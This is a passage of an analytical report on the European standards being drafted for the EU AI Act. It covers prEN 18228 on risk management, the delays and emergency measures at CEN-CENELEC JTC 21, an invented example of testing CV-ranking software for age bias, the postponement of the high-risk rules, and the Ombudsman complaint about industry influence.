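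EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, raised a different objection in *The role of standards and standardisation processes in the EU's Artificial Intelligence*, written while the Act was still a proposal. It wanted harmonised standards to cover only technical matters and leave the interpretation of fundamental rights to others. That would also prevent JTC 21 from setting an acceptable level of discrimination. Anyone who accepts both objections must want a legislator, regulator or court to set it.

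In defence of the draft, a standard for every sector cannot give one figure for systems as different as exam marking and the control of a power grid. The JRC accepted that general standards have this limit. The Act also leaves providers much discretion. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the Act's requirements as deliberately open-ended, with the provider responsible for judging the level of risk and choosing suitable measures. Article 9(5) requires that residual risk be "judged to be acceptable" but does not say who makes that judgement.

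This is a good reason for leaving out fixed levels, but it does not settle how much freedom a provider should have in choosing its own. The draft limits that freedom by requiring objective criteria and attention to the state of the art, which it defines as generally accepted good practice. An authority can compare a provider's criteria with that practice where it exists, but if the StandICT.eu contributor is right about the lack of methods, there is not yet much to compare them with.

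The guidance on rights is also weak in form because it is in an informative annex, which a provider can ignore and still conform to the standard. In an earlier version, a note to the definition of verification listed ways to check measures that protect fundamental rights, such as consulting affected groups and having independent experts review the system. CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 definition leaves out the note.

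If the Commission cited prEN 18228 in this form, a provider with lenient criteria could follow the process correctly and gain a presumption of conformity with the parts of Article 9 that the standard covers. An authority would then have to show that the criteria themselves fell short of the Act.

### The other drafts

The remaining main drafts deal with the system's data, technical performance and assessment. Their titles in CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 bibliography were:

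| Subject | Number | Title | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging, transparency and human oversight | Articles 12–14 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2: Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems | Article 15 |
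| Bias | prEN 18283 | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems | Article 10(2)(f) and (g) |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets in AI | Article 10 |
| Conformity assessment | – | Conformity assessment framework (description, not a title) | Article 43 |

The October 2025 draft also gives 18284 as the number of the conformity assessment text, evidently by mistake. It lists the evaluation standard for language systems as prEN ISO/IEC 23282, which indicates that JTC 21 was planning a European version of that SC 42 text as well.

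The dataset standard refers to the bias standard for some of its requirements, and prEN 18228 likewise refers to prEN 18229-1. CEN's catalogue entry *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows that this draft went to enquiry in the same month as prEN 18228. If the bias standard or prEN 18229-1 were delayed, the standard that relies on it would have a gap.

### An illustrative example: screening CVs

The company and figures in this example are invented. A provider that sells software for ranking job applicants from their CVs applies EN 18286 in December 2026. The system is high-risk under Annex III, but the requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027. If the provider has lawfully put the system on the market by then, it can keep selling it without meeting them as long as the design stays the same. The provider expects to redesign the system, so it prepares now.

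No outside body has to assess the system, since among Annex III systems only biometric ones can need that. The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, and its position is as follows:

| Provision | What authorities must presume | What the provider must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Nothing | That it has identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level |
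| Article 10, data | Nothing; the clause on data management serves Article 17 | That its data suit the jobs and applicants, and that it has examined them for bias |
| Article 11(1), first sentence | That it prepared the documentation before release and keeps it up to date | That the documentation has the contents required by Annex IV |
| Articles 12–14 | Nothing | That the software keeps logs, employers have usable instructions and recruiters can overrule the ranking |
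| Article 15 | Nothing | That accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are appropriate |
| Article 17(1) | Conformity, if the presumption extends to Section 3; for point (g), only with a risk management system that complies with Article 9 | On a literal reading of Article 40, every point |
| Article 17(2) | Nothing | That any simplified procedures suit its size and keep the required protection |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Nothing on a literal reading, although the draft table lists it | That it monitors the system effectively |

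For Article 9, the provider decides to follow the draft standard prEN 18228. Following the draft gives no presumption of conformity, and the text may change, but the records can serve as evidence. One risk is that the software ranks older applicants too low.

The provider first sets its criterion. When two CVs show equal qualifications, the one from an older applicant must reach the shortlist at least 95% as often as the one from a younger applicant. Management approves this criterion before anyone sees the test results, so nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

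The system's intended purpose is to help recruiters decide which CVs to read first. A foreseeable misuse is that recruiters read only the top of the list and reject everyone else. The hazard is a model trained on past hiring decisions that favoured younger people. If an employer relies on the ranking, a qualified 55-year-old may miss out on an interview because of their age, and will probably never find out why.

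To estimate the probability, the provider creates 1,000 pairs of CVs with the same qualifications but dates that suggest ages of 35 and 55. The younger version reaches the shortlist 300 times and the older one 210 times, or 70% as often. Severity is high because the software may affect thousands of applicants, few of whom could recover the lost opportunity. The 70% ratio is well below the limit, so the provider must reduce the risk.

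Article 9(5) puts design changes first, so the provider removes graduation years and retrains the model. Other clues to age remain, such as career length, so the provider adds an alert for employers whose shortlists contain unusually few older applicants. It also instructs recruiters not to use the ranking as a cut-off. In a second test, the younger versions reach the shortlist 300 times and the older ones 288 times. The ratio is now 96%, which meets the criterion.

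The provider must also check whether the change created new risks, for instance to women who have taken career breaks. To test for bias by ethnic origin or disability, it may need sensitive personal data. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, allows the provider to use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

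In the second test, the older versions still lost 12 places that the younger ones won. The provider can record this residual risk as acceptable under its own criterion, but an authority may question why the limit was 95% and not 99%. EU employment law also bans age discrimination, and a rejected applicant can rely on it whatever limit the provider chose.

After release, employers hold most of the data on who gets an interview. Where the provider cannot monitor a system without the deployer's help, EN 18286 requires the provider to put the necessary monitoring requirements in the instructions for use. The provider therefore instructs employers to compare shortlisting rates by age group every three months and report large differences. If the ratio of these rates falls below 95% among real applicants with similar qualifications, the provider has to reopen the risk analysis, even though the software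 passed its test before release.

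## From draft to Official Journal: votes, delays and citation

EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to citation. The other requested standards have to go through the same steps. If they take as long, any whose enquiry opens after 18 December 2026 will not be cited by 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

### The stages and who can stop a text

| Stage | What happens | Who can stop the text |
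|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A JTC 21 working group seeks consensus on a draft | The working group and, in practice, the Commission |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies vote and comment on the draft | The national bodies |
| Handling of comments | The working group revises the text | Nobody formally, though disputes can hold it up |
| Formal vote and publication | National bodies vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it | The national bodies |
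| Assessment and citation | The Commission compares the standard with its request and the AI Act | The Commission |
| After citation | The standard gives a presumption of conformity | The Commission, for instance after an objection by a member state or the European Parliament |

The Commission has no vote, but in November 2025 it told JTC 21 that it would assess every requested standard before the enquiry, according to the December issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The Commission had already reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements needed before it could cite the text. The drafting team responded with a comprehensive rewrite. A working group could ignore such a warning, but its standard would then have no legal effect.

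Anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment during the enquiry, even without belonging to the national standards body. Some countries close their consultations before the European deadline. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standardisation. Their experts can join the working groups, and the organisations can comment at both the enquiry and the formal vote, according to training slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026). The organisations are only observers on the technical committee.

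The Commission bases its final assessment on a checklist that it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, tests must be reproducible, and the text must not leave room for arbitrary choices or interpret the law. Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard such as EN 18286 cannot fully satisfy that criterion, because it is about the company. The Commission still cited EN 18286, so it evidently does not apply every criterion literally.

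### The history of EN 18286

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on the draft unanimously |
| 30 October 2025 | The enquiry opens |
| 22 January 2026 | The enquiry closes |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the standard |
| 30 July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC announces its publication |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |

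The opening date comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The date fits the other evidence because it makes the enquiry exactly 12 weeks long, the usual length.

Of the 349 days, 171 passed between the end of the enquiry and approval. If the formal vote lasted the usual eight weeks, the working group had about 12 weeks to deal with the comments. CEN published EN ISO/IEC 42001 only 34 days after its enquiry closed on 12 February 2026, but CEN was adopting a finished international text and had nothing to redraft.

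The Commission then took 94 days from approval to citation, although it must cite a suitable standard "without delay". It cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert records as published in the Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Such a decision can restrict a citation to parts of a standard, so a provider should check the Decision as well as Annex ZA before claiming a presumption of conformity.

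### Why the drafts were late

The delays had several overlapping causes. The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's November 2025 meeting, but far fewer can write testable requirements for, say, the quality of training data. In December 2025 the newsletter still carried a call for more contributions to the dataset standard.

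Disputes over scope also took time. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, its main objections concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. In autumn 2025 JTC 21 approved new scopes for both parts of prEN 18229. The risk management group had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft and was still clarifying which organisations the standard applied to.

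Smith adds that the Commission asked for standards on subjects that had no state of the art to write down. The order in which the drafts have advanced supports this explanation. Quality management, the first subject to be finished, had ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 as models. According to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, the drafts that most needed speeding up dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, for which JTC 21 had no comparable model. A shortage of experts alone would not explain that pattern, though it must have made the new subjects harder.

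The law was also changing. JTC 21 began work before the Act was final, and in June 2025 the Commission replaced the whole annex that described what the standards must contain. The later amendment of the Act matters less as a cause of delay. According to the newsletter, when the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it was not expected to affect JTC 21's work significantly.

Harmonised standards are often late in other fields too. Smith notes that the revision of the European cement standard EN 197-1 has been under way for more than a decade. Before the cybersecurity standard EN 18031 gained legal effect in 2025, nearly all makers of the radio equipment concerned had to plan for an outside assessment. Delays have milder consequences for most Annex III systems under the AI Act, because providers can assess these systems themselves without a harmonised standard.

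### The emergency measures of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, CEN-CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee the standards programme, postponed all new JTC 21 projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to the November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause lasts until the requested standards have completed their enquiries and the responsible working group has dealt with the comments.

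The boards took more drastic measures in mid-October. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry was positive. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

CMS reports that some JTC 21 experts objected, warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus, the core principle of standardisation, and could have serious unintended consequences. JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan to take these concerns into account.

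CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. It said it had consulted its institutional partners and the four funded organisations. Each of the six drafts would still go to its working group for final comments and then to a public enquiry. If CEN and CENELEC skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard. Work on that version would start immediately after publication.

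That defence works better against the objection to the drafting group than against the objection to skipping the vote. A small group can write a good first draft if others can correct it, but skipping the vote postpones the corrections. For example, a trade union might point out during the enquiry that a test for bias overlooks older applicants. If the enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC could still publish the test unchanged, and the Commission could cite it. A provider could then claim a presumption of conformity using a test known to be flawed, until the next version replaced the standard. The national bodies would also lose the chance to reject the final text, leaving the Commission as the only check before citation.

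CEN and CENELEC did not use the shortcut for EN 18286. iTeh's catalogue record shows that a formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. The scope and clause numbers also changed after the enquiry, so JTC 21 dealt with at least some of the comments before publication. No other requested standard is finished, so the shortcut has not yet produced a harmonised standard. Standards on more disputed subjects, such as bias, will be a better test of the shortcut.

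The working group on risk management set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. Such a catalogue might have been especially useful to providers with little experience of harm to fundamental rights.

### How the delay changed the Act

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying their start to the availability of harmonised standards and other support tools. Under that proposal, further delays to the standards could also have delayed the rules.

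Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The Regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. Without it, the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply when one standard had been published and none had been cited in the Official Journal.

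The European Union explains the postponement in the recitals. Standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were all late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected (recital 2). Keeping the August 2026 date would have put the effective application of the rules at risk and could have raised costs significantly (recital 40). JTC 21 was therefore only partly responsible, since some member states would not have had authorities ready to enforce the rules even if it had finished on time.

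The postponement is open to criticism because the standards were always voluntary. A provider of recruitment software could have tested for age discrimination and documented its risks without them, but applicants must now wait 16 months longer for that protection. The delay also has a lasting effect. Unchanged systems already on the market are exempt, and the exemption covers new units of the same type and model, so every system released during the extra 16 months can benefit from it.

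Companies that must comply with the Act help to write the standards, and delays to the standards have given them more time. This gives them an incentive to stall, though it is not evidence that anyone did so deliberately. Fixed dates are better than the Commission's proposal in this respect, because holding up a draft is not enough to postpone the law again. Recital 40 instead makes the Commission responsible for having support measures in place in time.

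### The complaint about industry influence and secrecy

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about industry dominance. The group asked for disclosure of the experts' affiliations and consultants' clients, public access to JTC 21's minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission replied in February 2026. It addressed influence by citing a survey of JTC 21's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts. It added that industry has a central role because companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. Small Business Standards, one of the four funded organisations, leads the working group responsible for quality and risk management.

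The survey is weak evidence against the complaint because it only counts people, and a company that pays five experts to work on a draft full-time may have more influence than ten academics who attend when they can. An "independent" expert may also have corporate clients, which is why the complaint included a request that consultants name them. The Commission acknowledged that the funded organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. ETUC, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standardisation work, of which AI is one part.

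The Commission argued that the Court of Justice's 2024 judgment on access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard has no legal effect before it is cited. It also said that disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another, and its online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

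The distinction is a sound reading of the judgment, but it leaves a gap in accountability. Experts settle the content of a standard before it is cited, and someone who obtains the finished text can see what a test requires but not who argued for it or which alternatives the experts rejected. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might also cover minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

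Anjinho's decision, dated 25 November 2026 and announced two days later, found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. It was also working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more transparent, and suggested how.

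The Ombudsman therefore did not find that the Commission had acted improperly. She supported the complainant's demand for more openness but did not order the publication of names or minutes. The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Commission does not run CEN or CENELEC. The Commission's strongest means of pressure on the two bodies may be its next standardisation request, in which it could ask for fuller reporting on who took part.

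### The remaining drafts

The table compares the plans that JTC 21 presented in late 2025 with the latest stage on record for each draft.

| Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Latest stage on record |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228, risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Enquiry, May 2026 |
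| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Committee ballot, December 2025 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | New draft before Christmas, comments resolved by the end of January | Redrafting, December 2025 |
| prEN 18283, bias | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 | Drafting, December 2025 |
| prEN 18284, datasets | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 | Drafting, December 2025 |
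| Conformity assessment framework | Enquiry by February 2026 | Drafting, December 2025 |

Part 1 of prEN 18229 reached its enquiry about four months later than planned. JTC 21 finished the risk management draft on time, but the enquiry on that draft did not begin until about five months later. The Commission assessed the draft in between, so assessing drafts earlier may have moved some of the waiting time from the end of the process to the middle. Earlier assessment is still an improvement if it prevents the Commission from rejecting a standard after all the votes.

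If the two drafts that went to enquiry in May 2026 progress as fast as EN 18286 did, CEN and CENELEC will approve them between mid-January and mid-February 2027, and the Commission will cite them between mid-April and mid-May. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, after the approval but before the citation.

M/613 does not specify what happens in that case. The more sensible reading is that its expiry ends only the period for delivering standards. The Commission's duty to assess and cite a suitable standard would continue, because it comes from Regulation 1025/2012. Without an extended or new request, CEN and CENELEC could publish anything delivered after February only as an ordinary European standard.

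Extending M/613 before the end of February would be safest, because otherwise experts would finish drafts without knowing whether the Commission could cite them.

Standards for products could be delayed further. According to recital 21 of the 2026 amendment, the planned joint standards for the AI Act and the Annex I product laws should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited. JTC 21 therefore has to finish most of its present work before anyone can complete the joint standards, although makers of Annex I products need them by August 2028.

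### When the Commission may write the rules itself

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if two conditions are met. The first is that it has requested a harmonised standard and one of these has happened:

- no European standards organisation accepted the request;
- the standard did not arrive by the deadline;
- the standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns;
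- the standard does not comply with the request.

The second condition is that the Commission has not cited a harmonised standard covering the requirements concerned and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, so the first condition is met for the late standards. The second is harder to satisfy while drafts are advancing. The Commission would find it difficult to claim that no risk management standard is coming when prEN 18228 has already been through an enquiry. It may have a stronger case for bias or datasets, particularly if those drafts have not reached enquiry by early 2027.

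The fundamental rights ground could apply to prEN 18228, which lets providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If the Commission concludes that this protects people too little, it can refuse citation and write common specifications for Article 9. It cannot write them while a citation for the same requirements remains in force. Objections that the draft neglects fundamental rights are therefore best raised before citation, when the Commission still has both options.

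Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry and civil society, and a committee of member states votes on the text. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

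Like Article 40, Article 41 does not mention the quality management duty. On a literal reading, the Commission could not have replaced EN 18286 with common specifications if that standard had failed.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to produce but gives no presumption of conformity. Common specifications would draw on much the same limited pool of experts as JTC 21. If the Commission waits until late 2027 to decide it needs them, they will probably arrive too late for providers of Annex III systems.
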